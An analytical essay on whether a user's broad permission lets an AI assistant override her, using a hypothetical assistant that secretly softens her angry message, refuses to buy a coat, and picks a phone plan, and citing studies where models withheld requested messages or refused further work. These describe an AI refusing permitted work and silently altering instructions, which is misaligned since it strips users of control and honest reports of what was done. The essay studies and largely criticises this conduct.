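- decisions that people make under extreme pressure, when they are not thinking clearly;
- decisions involving dangers that people do not understand or do not take seriously enough.

Even then, much depends on what the restriction takes away. Dworkin thinks a seat-belt law takes almost nothing away from drivers and reduces a high risk of serious injury. A ban on mountain climbing might also save lives, but it would take away an activity that may be central to a climber's idea of who she is.

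Angry and impossible to take back, the message to Ruth's brother fits Dworkin's list better than the coat does.

Dworkin also explains why people should care about the grounds for an interference as well as the interference itself. He admits that he often doesn't fasten his seat belt, even though he weighs the risk and inconvenience much as everyone else does and concludes that he should. He contrasts himself with a man who knows the risks equally well but gives enormous weight to the nuisance of buckling up. Dworkin thinks this man is irrational too, but finds the case for interfering with him weaker, because it means correcting his values. He observes that people are more reluctant to consent to interference when the disagreement is about values, and warns that what looks like a dispute over what is rational may be a dispute over values.

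Ruth might happily let an assistant stop her from forgetting about the flat, but never let it decide that she cares too much about clothes. The assistant could justify either kind of correction as what she would want "on reflection", and it can't tell from what she typed which kind she meant.

Unlike a government, the assistant can't fine Ruth or send her to prison, so the comparison is partly unfair to it. But it also gave her less notice of its rule than a government would. Drivers can read the seat-belt law before they get into the car, while Ruth learned that her assistant had a rule about expensive clothes only when it applied the rule to her.

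### When patients decline to be told

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they treat her. On the usual account, the patient must have the capacity to decide, the doctor must tell her what matters, and she must understand it and agree to the treatment voluntarily. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) draws a longer list of criteria from law, philosophy and computing. By these criteria, consent should be observable to others. The person giving it should be mentally fit, paying attention and free from coercion, and her beliefs should be true and complete. The person receiving it should not dominate or mislead her.

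Ruth falls short mainly because her beliefs are incomplete, but so are every patient's. A surgeon, for example, doesn't describe each stitch. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

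The second half of that test is awkward for a personal assistant. A new assistant might not realise that Ruth would mind a change to a letter, but one that has read a year of her mail has much less excuse. If it knows her well enough to soften her words, it should be able to guess that she would want to be told about the change.

Patients may also decline information. The same judgment allows a doctor not to discuss the risks with a patient who makes clear that she would rather not hear about them, and the Council of Europe's convention on human rights and biomedicine protects a patient's wish not to know. A patient's consent can therefore be valid even if she is uninformed, because she may have chosen not to know. A defender could say that Ruth made this choice, since she was tired of questions, trusted the assistant, and told it to get on with things.

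The comparison works for the phone plan. A woman who says "just give me whichever antibiotic you think best" has left a minor choice to her doctor, and he needn't describe the alternatives. But a patient who waives a list of complications still knows she is having her hip replaced. She is declining details about an act she has agreed to, whereas Ruth had not agreed to any act that resembled a refusal. The patient also knows there is something she is choosing not to hear. Ruth had no chance to decline an explanation of how the assistant handles disagreements, because it didn't offer one.

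A person can be tired of questions and still want to be told things. A busy manager may want her deputy to stop asking which hotel to book but still expect to find its name in her calendar. The assistant could have spared Ruth every question about her message by sending it exactly as she wrote it.

A waiver also doesn't override a later refusal. If the patient who didn't want to hear about her hip operation says on the way to the operating theatre that she no longer wants it, the surgeon can't go ahead on the grounds that she left everything to him.

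### Broad consent to research

Medical research offers a closer parallel, because some participants agree to things that nobody could describe to them. A biobank stores blood, tissue and other samples for many researchers to use over many years. *The biobank consent debate* explains that valid informed consent normally requires telling participants who the researchers are, what the research is for and what risks it carries. A biobank can't tell today's donors these things about a study that nobody will think of for another fifteen years. *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* (Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) describes the inability to obtain fully informed specific consent as perhaps the most significant ethical concern about research on this scale.

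Many biobanks ask for broad consent, in which the donor agrees once to a wide range of future research. According to *Biobanks and the right to control*, biobanks should still tell the donor what types of researcher will use the sample, what they will use it for, and what kinds of risk and burden she may face.

The case against broad consent is almost the same as the case against Ruth's permission. In *Can Broad Consent be Informed Consent?*, Sheehan (2011) reports the objection that a donor who lacks specific information about how her sample will be used cannot consent fully autonomously, and that relying on her consent is therefore unethical.

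Supporters of broad consent often answer that the research is valuable and the risk to donors very low. Sheehan (2011), in *Broad consent is informed consent*, a letter to the *BMJ*, considers this argument unproductive. Even people who agree on the risks and benefits will weigh them differently, and some care much more than others about controlling their personal information. The same problem arises for a company that defends its assistant by showing that it leaves users better off. That may be an excellent reason to buy the assistant, but it doesn't show any particular user agreed to what it did.

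Sheehan instead defends broad consent by appealing to autonomy. He argues that broad and specific consent are the same kind of consent applied to different kinds of choice, and that a donor needs the information relevant to the choice she is making. Someone deciding whether to join a cancer trial needs to know about that trial, while someone deciding whether to give blood to a biobank needs to know about the biobank. The biobank donor's decision is not defective just because she doesn't know about studies that don't yet exist.

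This seems right, so the critic can't win merely by pointing out that Ruth didn't foresee the coat. Her consent depends on whether she understood the general choice she was making, which was to let a program act on its own estimate of her considered wishes. To understand that choice, she needed to know roughly when the program would act on its estimate, when it would check with her, and what it would do if she told it something different. She didn't know any of this, so her consent falls short even by a standard that is generous to general permissions.

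Biobanks also give donors protections that Ruth lacks. An independent ethics committee typically has to approve new studies and judge whether each proposed use fits what donors agreed to. Ruth's assistant judges for itself whether softening a message counts as doing what she wanted. Donors can also usually withdraw, and a biobank that accepts a withdrawal doesn't keep using the sample because it thinks the donor would agree on reflection.

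Some bioethicists would give donors more control through "meta-consent", in which people decide in advance how researchers should ask them about different kinds of study. A donor might accept all cancer research without further questions but want a request each time a company is involved. This is a second-order choice in Sunstein's sense. *The biobank consent debate* argues that meta-consent is not the solution. Meta-consent also doesn't remove the need for information, because a donor who doesn't know what commercial research involves can't easily decide whether she wants to be asked about it. Ruth would have the same difficulty if her assistant asked on the first day which of her instructions it may improve.

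### Specific purposes in data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has one of the most demanding legal definitions of consent. When a company relies on consent to use someone's personal data, that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person may withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier uses of the data unlawful.

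"Specific" here refers to purposes. A bookshop with a customer's permission to email her about new novels needn't ask again before every email, but that permission doesn't allow it to sell her address to an insurer. The regulation's preamble relaxes this for science by allowing people to consent to certain areas of research when researchers can't fully identify the purpose at the time they collect the data.

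A purpose makes consent specific only if it rules something out. The bookshop and its customer can both see that selling her address has nothing to do with telling her about new novels. A defender could point out that Ruth also specified a purpose, which was to get what she would want on reflection. But almost anything an assistant does for a user could count as serving that purpose, including refusing her orders, and the assistant is the one deciding what she would want. A more modest purpose, such as "Keep my phone bill under $40 a month", would limit the assistant much more effectively.

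Data protection also shows how little a formal request for consent can achieve. Singh traces modern practice to the doctrine of notice and choice, which Alan Westin made influential in 1967. Under this doctrine, a company respects people's privacy if it tells them what it will do with their information and asks them to agree. Companies adopted it widely because it is easy to implement. Singh objects that users can't work out how companies will share, analyse and combine their information, and that they accept whatever terms they see because the terms are complicated and non-negotiable. Lillehammer, in *Autonomy, consent and the “non-ideal” case*, similarly complains that agreeing to the terms when buying something like a plane ticket online can have little to do with anyone's autonomy.

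Showing Ruth forty pages about how the assistant weighs competing preferences wouldn't have solved her problem. She would have clicked "accept", and the assistant's maker would have had a better legal defence, but she would have had no better idea of what to expect. Singh wants agents to seek consent in a way that is "explicit yet not tedious". The assistant might have asked Ruth one question before she gave the instruction: "Do you want an assistant that may sometimes change your wording or decline an order?" She could have answered in a few seconds, and the assistant would have learned more from her answer than from her acceptance of forty pages.

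### What the law of agency allows

The law has long had rules for people who act on behalf of others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American version, and courts treat it as highly authoritative although it is not a statute. An agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. A program is not a person, so the law could at most treat the company behind it as Ruth's agent, and a court might decide that the company isn't one. The rules are still a useful guide to how much a general permission can cover.

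The Restatement (Third) of Agency defines an agent's actual authority by what he reasonably believes "at the time of taking action". He must believe that the principal wants him to act in this way, and the belief must fit what she has conveyed to him. Believing that the act would be good for her, or that she once wanted something of the kind, isn't enough. Ruth's assistant could reasonably believe that she wanted it to pick a phone plan, but not that she wanted it to send a different message, because she had asked it to send the message as written.

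An agent must also follow the principal's lawful instructions. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, calls this duty distinctive of agency and connects it with the agent's duty of loyalty, which guides how he interprets those instructions. A defender can point out that if Ruth orders her usual coffee and the price has tripled overnight, a loyal agent should suspect that she doesn't know, and ask. But interpreting an instruction loyally is different from replacing it. DeMott writes that letting an agent decide on his own to disregard lawful instructions is "antithetical to the principal's control", and without that control there is no agency.

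The principal can end the agent's authority whenever she likes by telling him so, even if she has agreed not to, though she may then have to pay him for breaking a contract. DeMott observes that agency law may give more weight to changes of mind than other areas of law do. The principal needn't use any special words, because the agent's authority also ends when circumstances should lead him to conclude that she would no longer assent to his acting for her. If she hires him to sell her house and then tells him that she has decided to stay in it, his authority to sell it ends.

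The exceptions fit what the cases of self-binding suggested. An agent can keep authority after the principal loses capacity if the principal has arranged this in writing. A person can also grant an irrevocable power to protect someone else's interest, as a borrower may do for a lender. Neither exception applies to Ruth, who has not lost capacity or promised anyone anything.

#### Consent to disloyalty

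Section 8.06 of the Restatement comes closest to a ban on blanket consent. An agent may not take secret payments from third parties, deal with the principal on behalf of the other side, compete with her, or use her property or confidential information for his own ends. The principal can consent to such conduct on two conditions. First, the agent must obtain her consent in good faith, deal fairly with her and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect her judgment. Second, the consent must concern either a specific act or "acts or transactions of a specified type" that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship.

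Suppose the maker of Ruth's assistant earns a commission from one phone company. Ruth could consent to that as a specified type of transaction. She could even decline to hear details such as the size of the commissions, because the first condition doesn't require disclosure of facts that the principal has said she doesn't wish to know. The second condition has no such exception, so she can't validly excuse every disloyal act in advance without saying what type of act she means.

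Section 8.06 covers only the duties of loyalty, and the assistant that refused the coat wasn't necessarily disloyal, since it could have refused without anyone profiting. It failed to follow an instruction, which falls under a different section. DeMott notes that principals and agents have more freedom to set terms for how well the agent must perform, and that these terms can be less specific than a principal's consent to disloyalty. The objection to refusing the coat is that the principal still had the right to give instructions.

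The rule matters more for the phone plan, because it gives legal support to the earlier point that Ruth's permission doesn't cover choices that quietly favour the maker's partners. According to DeMott, a principal who hires an agent in an industry where self-dealing is customary has not consented to it if she doesn't know about the custom. So the company couldn't defend itself by saying that everyone knows assistants work this way. DeMott also describes *Martin v. Heinold Commodities*, in which an Illinois court held that a broker had to explain its complicated fees to prospective clients before they signed up, because they had no other way to find out about them.

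#### Silence and hidden terms

An agent's authority can grow without anyone writing it down. If the principal sees him go a little beyond his instructions and doesn't object, the agent may reasonably conclude that he can do the same again. Suppose the assistant keeps replacing Ruth's usual detergent with a cheaper one, and she notices but doesn't complain. After a few months, it can fairly treat such substitutions as part of its job.

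The law is stricter about approval given after the agent has acted. DeMott explains that a principal can ratify an unauthorized act only if she knows the material facts about it. Ruth couldn't ratify the softened message because she didn't know that the assistant had changed it, and recording the change in a log wouldn't have helped. In *Zendejas v. Redman*, a man hired an agent to find a horse for his son. The agent found one, concealed important facts about its history, and did not mention that he was also working for its owner. When the horse proved untrainable and the buyer sued, the agent argued that the law treats a principal as knowing whatever his agent knows. The court rejected the argument because that rule protects outsiders who deal with the principal through an agent and gives the agent no defence against his own principal.

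Auction contracts seem to count against all this. When someone consigns a painting to an auction house, the house becomes her agent, but it usually reserves some powers for itself in the contract. The house may consult outside experts about the painting even if she explicitly objects, and may cancel a sale if it believes in good faith that the buyer could hold it liable for a wrong attribution. DeMott explains that these powers lie outside the house's duties to the seller, so it can use them against her instructions and to her detriment. A company could write similar terms for an assistant and reserve the right to decline any purchase.

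The seller's consent to those terms allows the house to protect its own interests. It doesn't allow the house to claim that it is carrying out her real wishes when it calls in an expert she has rejected. Likewise, a company that reserved the right to refuse orders that look like fraud would be protecting itself and the shops it deals with, which isn't paternalism. If it reserved the right to refuse orders that were bad for Ruth, the contract might make those refusals lawful, but they would be based on the company's terms rather than on Ruth's own decision about how she wanted to live, as the consent answer requires.

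### Handing over a portfolio

Investment management shows that people can give very wide permissions and still know what they are doing. Under a discretionary mandate, a client lets a manager buy and sell investments for her without asking about each trade. She usually can't predict any of his purchases. But they will have agreed on an objective, a level of risk, the types of investment he may use and his fee, and she may have excluded particular industries.

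A wider permission also brings wider duties. DeMott cites a court as saying that when clients make their own investment decisions, the broker owes them fiduciary duties only from when they place an order until he carries it out. The court contrasted this with a broker who manages the account at his own discretion. The European Union's MiFID II rules, which took effect in 2018, required managers to find out about a client's finances, goals and ability to bear losses before investing for her, and to report to her regularly afterwards. Managers also had to tell retail clients promptly if the portfolio lost 10 percent of its value within a reporting period.

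Suppose Ines gives a manager $200,000 to invest for her retirement, on the condition that he puts no more than 5 percent into any one company. He spends $8,000 on shares in a copper mine she has never heard of. The mine floods and the shares become worthless. Ines didn't foresee this loss, but she had agreed to let him invest up to $10,000 in any company he chose, and she knew that companies sometimes fail. If he had spent $30,000 on the mine, he would have gone beyond her permission even if the shares had doubled in value.

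The limits let Ines agree to a range of outcomes without knowing which one she would get. She could also compare her returns with the wider market's and dismiss the manager if he kept doing badly. Ruth set no limit on the stakes. She would also find it much harder to tell a good delegate from a bad one, because she has no equivalent of a market index for "what I would want on reflection".

Some managers refuse to take orders about individual trades. If Ines phones to have the copper shares sold, such a manager might tell her that he makes those decisions. This looks rather like the refusal of the coat, except that he would have told her about this policy at the start, as part of the service she was buying, and nobody gave Ruth such notice. Ines can also still end the mandate and sell the shares herself.

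### Accepting a process without knowing the outcome

All these practices support one part of the defender's reply, that every delegation is incomplete. Lillehammer calls it incoherent for a client to insist that a contract cover every eventuality. Singh makes the same point about business contracts and adds that people in continuing relationships can renegotiate as problems come up.

As with the gardener, consent can cover more than a person had in mind, and Lillehammer adds that shared expectations determine how much more. If he lets a student take some of his books, his permission doesn't let her take all of them, even though "some" is consistent with "all" in formal logic. Users and assistants have had little time to develop shared expectations, so a general permission to an assistant probably covers less than the same words would between old friends.

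A bolder reply is that people can consent to a process and thereby accept whatever comes out of it. Two neighbours who disagree about a fence might ask an arbitrator to settle the matter. The loser can't complain that she never agreed to this result, because she knew she might lose and agreed to accept the decision even if she thought it was wrong. Her general consent binds her even when she objects, although she gave it without knowing the outcome. If Ruth's instruction worked like that, the assistant could refuse the coat.

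But the arbitrator's decision binds the loser, much as a loan binds a borrower, because the other party gave something up in return. Ruth's instruction involved no such exchange. The arbitrator also heard the losing neighbour's side before deciding. Ruth's assistant had already formed a view of what she would say on reflection, and treated what she actually said as a mistake.

A person can consent to a language model's judgment without knowing how it arrives at an answer. Critics would again be asking for too much if they said that nobody can consent because even the model's makers can't fully explain this. The neighbours don't know how the arbitrator's brain works either, but they know what question she will decide, that she will listen to both of them and has no stake in the fence, and what they can do if she breaks the rules. Ruth could have known as much about her assistant without understanding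 neural networks, if its maker had told her and had tested that the assistant reliably behaved that way.

The difference between consenting to a process and consenting to a standard also matters when the assistant makes a mistake. Suppose it compares phone plans carefully and picks one that Ruth turns out to dislike. If she consented only to what she would want on reflection, the plan falls outside her permission, as would every other honest error. If she consented to a careful attempt, her permission covers the plan, and she has been unlucky. The second reading is more sensible, since anyone who delegates expects some mistakes. But it makes her knowledge of the process more important, because she can hardly have accepted the errors of a method if she didn't know that it included overruling her.

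### What the user needs to know

A user who gives a general permission doesn't need to foresee each act. She does need to know:

- the purpose, in terms definite enough that some acts would clearly fall outside it;
- the range of things the delegate may do, including whether it may change or refuse what she asks for;
- the stakes, or how much she could lose through one decision or many;
- whose interests the delegate serves, including who pays it;
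- how to find out what it has done and how to stop it.

Learning about decisions as the assistant makes them can partly make up for knowing less beforehand. If Ruth hears about each decision at once and can easily reverse it, the range of decisions she permits can be fairly vague, because she will learn what it includes with little harm. When she can't reverse a decision, stopping the assistant afterwards doesn't help her, so she needs a clearer idea beforehand of what it might do.

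A cheap phone plan that she can cancel next month is therefore well within her permission, provided the assistant tells her about it and nobody paid to influence the choice. A contract for a new phone at $80 a month for two years is more doubtful. It commits her to $1,920, and most people would expect an assistant to check before spending that much of their money. A general permission covers gap-filling more easily than any other kind of act, but it still doesn't cover stakes beyond anything she is likely to have had in mind.

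A general permission can cover small departures from what Ruth asks. If she misspells her brother's name, the assistant may correct it, since nearly everyone would expect and welcome that. But softening two angry sentences changes what she is telling him, and she had asked the assistant to send the message as written. She could have agreed to this by typing, "when I'm angry, tone down my messages to family, and don't show me the changes". She would then have specified a type of act and waived information about each instance, much as a principal may under section 8.06. Her consent would have answered the charge of paternalism, though her brother might still feel deceived. But she would have had to give it explicitly, because her general instruction was much too vague to imply it.

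Refusing to buy the coat is different, because more information alone would not have made Ruth's permission cover it. Suppose the assistant had explained everything on the list, including that it might decline orders that conflicted with her savings plan, and she had still given the same instruction. It would then have had good grounds to hold the order and remind her about the flat. But she would also have known that she could stop it, most naturally by telling it to buy the coat anyway. To keep refusing after that, the assistant would need her to have agreed beforehand that telling it to go ahead would not be enough, and that agreement would be a self-binding directive rather than a general permission.

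## Can a user delegate the reading of her own deeper interests?

Ruth could have consented more carefully by typing, "If I order something and you are sure I'd reject it on reflection, refuse, even if I insist." Unlike her original instruction, this explicitly allows the assistant to refuse her and tells it to disregard her objections. But the assistant would still have to judge what she would reject on reflection, so its opinion about her deeper interests would determine both what it should do and whether it had permission to do it.

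### Limits that the delegate interprets

Ines could check a statement to see whether her fund manager had kept to his 5 percent limit, but Ruth has nothing similar to check. If she protests that she has thought about it and wants the coat, the assistant can conclude that she has not thought about it properly.

Human delegates also interpret vague instructions. A trustee who may spend money "for the child's benefit" has to decide what benefits the child, but a judge who hears a complaint can look at the child's school fees and reports and form her own view. What Ruth would want on reflection depends on facts about Ruth, and she is the best witness to them. But she has instructed the assistant to discount her testimony whenever it thinks she hasn't reflected.

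Inferring a user's deeper interests takes a lot of interpretation, as the system in *Behavior Latticing* illustrates. It collects observations of what someone does on a computer, and a language model groups them and infers the motives behind each group. The system then groups those inferences to reach broader ones. In one of the paper's examples, a user juggles administrative tasks. The system suggests that she overcommits if it pairs these tasks with her volunteering for extra work in her lab, but suggests "productive procrastination" if it pairs them with her unfinished high-priority work. An assistant might decline invitations for her on the first reading and hide her administrative tasks on the second.

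Such inferences can be useful. In a trial with 12 people, actions based on them did significantly better at addressing the participants' underlying needs and were just as useful in the short term. In a separate evaluation with 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, the inferences scored higher than an existing method for depth (1.17 against −0.37) but lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). But the system is meant to reach conclusions that users may not have realized. If a user rejects one, the conclusion may be wrong, or she may not have realized it yet. This hardly matters when the system only makes suggestions, because she can ignore them, but if it can refuse her orders, she needs some way to prove it wrong.

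A user could say in advance what counts as reflection, for example that she has reflected if she still wants something after two nights. The assistant could then hold an order for two nights, and anyone could check whether it had held one longer. But this works because the assistant no longer makes the final judgment about whether she has reflected.

### If she can grant the permission, can she withdraw it?

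The more careful instruction also raises a problem about authority. If Ruth's actual judgment, as opposed to the judgment she would have on reflection, has the authority to decide how the assistant treats her, then she used that authority to grant the permission, and it seems she can use it again to withdraw the permission when she orders the coat. If only her reflective judgment has that authority, then typing the instruction authorized nothing. To defend the override by consent, the assistant's defender has to treat her actual judgment as decisive when she types the instruction but irrelevant when she orders the coat.

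It doesn't help to say that her reflective self would also have agreed to the arrangement, since the same may be true of Nora.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar case. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. The paper scores an assistant's actions with a reward function that depends on the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, so the same action can score well in one state of mind and badly in another. Sometimes no way of acting is best by the standards of every state of mind she could be in. The scores alone don't determine what the assistant should do in those cases, and someone has to choose which state of mind counts.

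They compare eight ways of choosing. Four of them correspond to positions in the dispute about Ruth:

| Whose evaluation counts | In Ruth's case | What it implies for the coat |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | Ruth giving the careful instruction | Refuse, if the assistant is sure |
| The person at each moment | Ruth ordering the coat | Buy it |
| The person at the end | Ruth looking back | Depends on what she comes to think |
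| One state of mind chosen as the correct one | Ruth fully informed and reflective | Depends on an estimate of that state |

Carroll and colleagues find that all eight either tend to reward the assistant for influencing people in undesirable ways or are too cautious to be practical. They doubt that any definitive standard exists, but note that people help one another acceptably without one. The defender wanted Ruth's consent to settle the choice in the table. However, Ruth makes one choice when she gives the instruction and another when she insists on the coat, so the assistant needs some further reason to follow the earlier choice.

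The power to grant a permission doesn't always include the power to withdraw it. A borrower can't cancel a loan by changing his mind, and Odysseus can't release himself, because he met the conditions for a binding earlier instruction. So the dilemma doesn't prove that every override fails. But nobody has lent Ruth anything, so the defender has to rely on a reason like the one that binds Odysseus.

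### Judgment that fails in a known kind of case

The most promising reply is that a person's judgment can be sound in general but unsound in a particular kind of case that she knows about. A colour-blind man trusts himself to buy his own clothes but asks his wife whether two socks match. If she says they don't, he believes her, even though they look identical to him. He is being consistent, because he uses his own judgment to decide when not to rely on his eyes. Walter does the same when he asks his assistant to block large gift card purchases. His actual judgment has authority throughout, and he has used it to make an exception.

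This reply works only if someone can recognize the exceptional cases without already knowing the right answer. That is possible when the exceptions are "matching socks" or "gift cards for more than $50", but not when they are "whenever I'm wrong" or "whenever I would disagree on reflection". Ruth's careful instruction amounts to the last of these.

*When History Overrides Intent* includes two user reports from public forums that show the difference. In the first, a programmer starting a project told an assistant not to write complete code, in order to learn how to design the software. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. In the second, a user asked for one more image prompt and called it the final attempt. The assistant listed the images the user had tried that day, pointed out that there had already been several "final"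 attempts, called this procrastination and refused to continue. The programmer had told the assistant what to refuse and why, but in the second case the assistant decided both itself.

The same paper tested whether a shared history makes language models resist new instructions. Six models each talked for ten rounds with a simulated executive about his decision to remove an employee called Alex. The executive then asked for a message that went against the direction of the conversation, such as an offer to take Alex back. When five of the models received these requests with no prior conversation, they wrote the message all 130 times. After the conversations, the six models withheld it in 73 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld it in 41 of its 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

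One model, Kimi K2.6, wrote the offer to Alex in 8 of 15 runs when the executive had consistently defended his decision, but in only 4 of 15 when he had wavered. The samples are small, but the difference is worrying. The paper suggests that his wavering made the new decision easier to treat as unstable. Yet someone who wavers before reversing a decision may be doing what people mean by reflecting. An assistant that treats hesitation as a sign of poor judgment could hold Ruth to her old plans most firmly when she has thought hardest about changing them.

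A defender could instead distinguish Ruth's judgment about coats from her judgment about whom to trust with decisions about coats. People often choose good doctors without being able to diagnose themselves. On this view, the assistant may disregard "buy the coat" because Ruth is bad at such choices, but respect the delegation because she is good at choosing delegates. But if she then says, "I know what you think, and I want to decide this one myself", she is judging who should decide, which the defender has just said she does well.

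### Berlin's warning about the "real" self

In his 1958 Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned against justifying interference by appealing to a hidden self. People want to be their own masters but sometimes feel enslaved by their passions, so they distinguish a higher self, which reasons and considers the long run, from a lower self that follows impulse. Berlin thought this distinction might be harmless at first. It becomes dangerous when somebody else claims to know what the higher self wants, because he can then bully a person in the name of that person's "real" will.

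Berlin accepts that others may know better than a person what is good for him, and that he may occasionally benefit from being coerced for his own good. Berlin objects to the further claim that the person has therefore chosen it and is not being coerced. He calls this a "monstrous impersonation", the source of the title of Pope's article, because it treats what someone would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses.

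In Ruth's case, the assistant could write, "I think you'll regret this coat, so I won't order it." She could dispute that, and everyone could see that the assistant was overriding her. If it wrote, "You have decided against the coat", it would be attributing to her a decision she never made. The consent argument relies on a similar step, from her agreement that the assistant should follow her reflective wishes to her agreement to this particular refusal.

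A defender can reply that Berlin's rulers appoint themselves, while Ruth appointed her assistant. This difference explains why her assistant may act on a guess about her wishes when a stranger may not, but it doesn't turn the guess into her choice. Similarly, a shareholder who can't attend a meeting may appoint someone to vote for her on a merger. His vote counts as hers, but appointing him doesn't mean she has formed an opinion about the merger, and if she attends after all, she can usually vote herself.

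Berlin also separates who governs a person from how much they interfere with her. A liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects far more freedom than a democracy leaves its citizens. *Two Concepts of Liberty*, an archive page on the lecture of the same name, reproduces a 1962 interview in which Berlin describes people who care only about who governs them. How much of their lives is controlled seems comparatively unimportant to them, as long as the authority comes from themselves and those in charge understand their interests. Ruth's "you know me" expresses much the same attitude. Her consent may show that the assistant's authority comes from her, but it doesn't show how much of her life she still runs.

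Berlin's warning has limits. He says that the idea of self-mastery has historically lent itself to this abuse, but an assistant's refusal to order a coat is far from tyranny. He also doesn't rule out every appeal to what a person would want if she were thinking clearly. Walter's assistant can refuse to buy the gift cards and admit that it is frustrating what he wants now, because its defence is that he asked it to refuse in such cases.

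### Who is right when they disagree?

An assistant can be right most of the time and still be wrong in most of its disagreements with Ruth. Its overall accuracy is therefore not enough reason for it to sometimes overrule her, though even someone who accepts that she has the authority to decide may think it is.

Suppose Ruth faces 1,000 yes-or-no choices and gets 950 of them right, judged by what she thinks later. The assistant is right in 90 percent of cases, and its mistakes are independent of hers. Of the 950 choices she gets right, it gets 95 wrong. Of the 50 she gets wrong, it gets 45 right. So they disagree 140 times, and the assistant is right in 45 of them. If it overrode her every time they disagreed, about two-thirds of its overrides would be mistakes.

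The result changes if Ruth gets only 800 of the choices right:

| Invented example | Ruth is right in 950 | Ruth is right in 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth is right and the assistant is wrong | 95 | 80 |
| The assistant is right and Ruth is wrong | 45 | 180 |
| Total disagreements | 140 | 260 |
| Share of disagreements the assistant gets right | 32% | 69% |
| Right choices if the assistant always overrides | 900 | 900 |

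In general, if Ruth is right in a share *u* of cases and the assistant in a share *a*, and their mistakes are independent, then:

share of disagreements the assistant gets right = *a*(1 − *u*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *u*) + *u*(1 − *a*)]

This is more than half only when *a* is greater than *u*. So to justify overriding Ruth, the assistant has to be better than she is at the choices in question, not just good at them.

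Ruth and the assistant may not make independent mistakes, because an assistant that has learned about her from her own messages could share her blind spots. If, in the first case, it is also wrong on 30 of the 50 choices she gets wrong, but still right 900 times overall, the two disagree only 90 times. The assistant is right in 20 of these disagreements, or 22 percent. Always overriding her still leaves her with the assistant's 900 right choices instead of her own 950, however their mistakes overlap.

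Overrides look better when they apply only where Ruth does badly. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 choices are evening purchases, and she gets 70 of those right and 880 of the other 900. If her mistakes and the assistant's are independent, they disagree about 34 evening purchases, and the assistant is right about 27 of them, or 79 percent. Overriding her only on evening purchases raises the number of right choices from 950 to 970. In the other 900 cases, the assistant would be right in only 18 of 106 disagreements. The known kind of case is therefore also one where overriding can produce more right choices.

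Another way to select cases would be to let the assistant override the user only when it is very confident. But if it is 95 percent sure that Ruth will regret a purchase and she then insists on it, the assistant should become less sure, since she usually knows her own wishes. Its maker would have to test how often its confident predictions are right when users disagree with them.

These rates are also hard to measure. If the assistant refuses to buy the coat, Ruth never finds out whether she would have been glad to own it, so the assistant's mistaken refusals go unrecorded. It could learn more by buying what she orders and asking her a month later whether she is glad she has it. That works for a coat, since regretting it would do her little harm, but not for an angry message that ends a friendship.

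Like Sunstein's comparison of costs, these figures don't give the assistant permission to act, but Ruth can use them to decide which permissions are worth giving. After looking at her record of evening purchases, she might ask the assistant to hold future ones until morning. If she judges well in the morning, she will cancel most of the 27 bad decisions and keep the 7 good ones, which a refusal would also have blocked.

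### Whose idea of the long term?

The calculation assumes that the assistant's mistakes are random, but they may all be biased in the same direction. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what happens when language models judge what would be good for a person instead of predicting what she would choose. The title comes from political theory, in which a delegate votes as the voters would and a trustee votes for what he thinks is in their interest.

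GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, then voted on 15 policies on behalf of these people. Experts broadly agreed about five of the policies, such as vaccination and water fluoridation. The other ten, such as abortion and the minimum wage, were contested. Each policy also appeared in a version that took the opposite side.

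In the delegate condition, a model predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee condition, it scored from 0 to 100 how good each outcome would be for the person, either in the short and long term or over six five-year periods. A formula combined the scores, with varying weight on the future, and the vote went to the option with the higher total. The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without mentioning any voter, and called this the model's default.

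On the contested policies, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the model's default:

| Votes matching the model's default on contested policies | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles, all models | 78% | 81% |
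| Democratic profiles, all models | 92% | 86% |

Profiles with incomes under $50,000 also moved from 54 to 76 percent, while those above $100,000 moved only from 73 to 78. Margaret, one of the imaginary voters, is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted that she might oppose a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it gave the pension a long-term score of 90 for her, against 40 for no pension, and so voted for it.

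The trustee votes also moved towards expert opinion on the five policies where experts agree, except with GPT-4o mini. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent. This may be a real benefit, but it can't be distinguished from the bias in this experiment, because the models' defaults almost always matched the experts' view. A model that replaced each voter's opinion with its own would have produced the same improvement.

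The experiment has other limits. No real person said whether the predictions were accurate or whether she would endorse the trustee's vote, and newer models may behave differently. The trustee prompts also asked what would benefit the voter rather than what she would want on reflection. Margaret might think it over for a year, understand exactly what the pension would do for her, and still oppose it on principle. A vote also affects other people, so it isn't a pure case of acting for someone's own good.

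Still, the result suggests that Ruth's assistant could exceed her permission without anyone noticing, by giving her the model's long-term view when she asked for her own. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define a person's flourishing. If trustee judgments drift towards a model's defaults, the company that trained the model in effect decides what flourishing means for millions of users.

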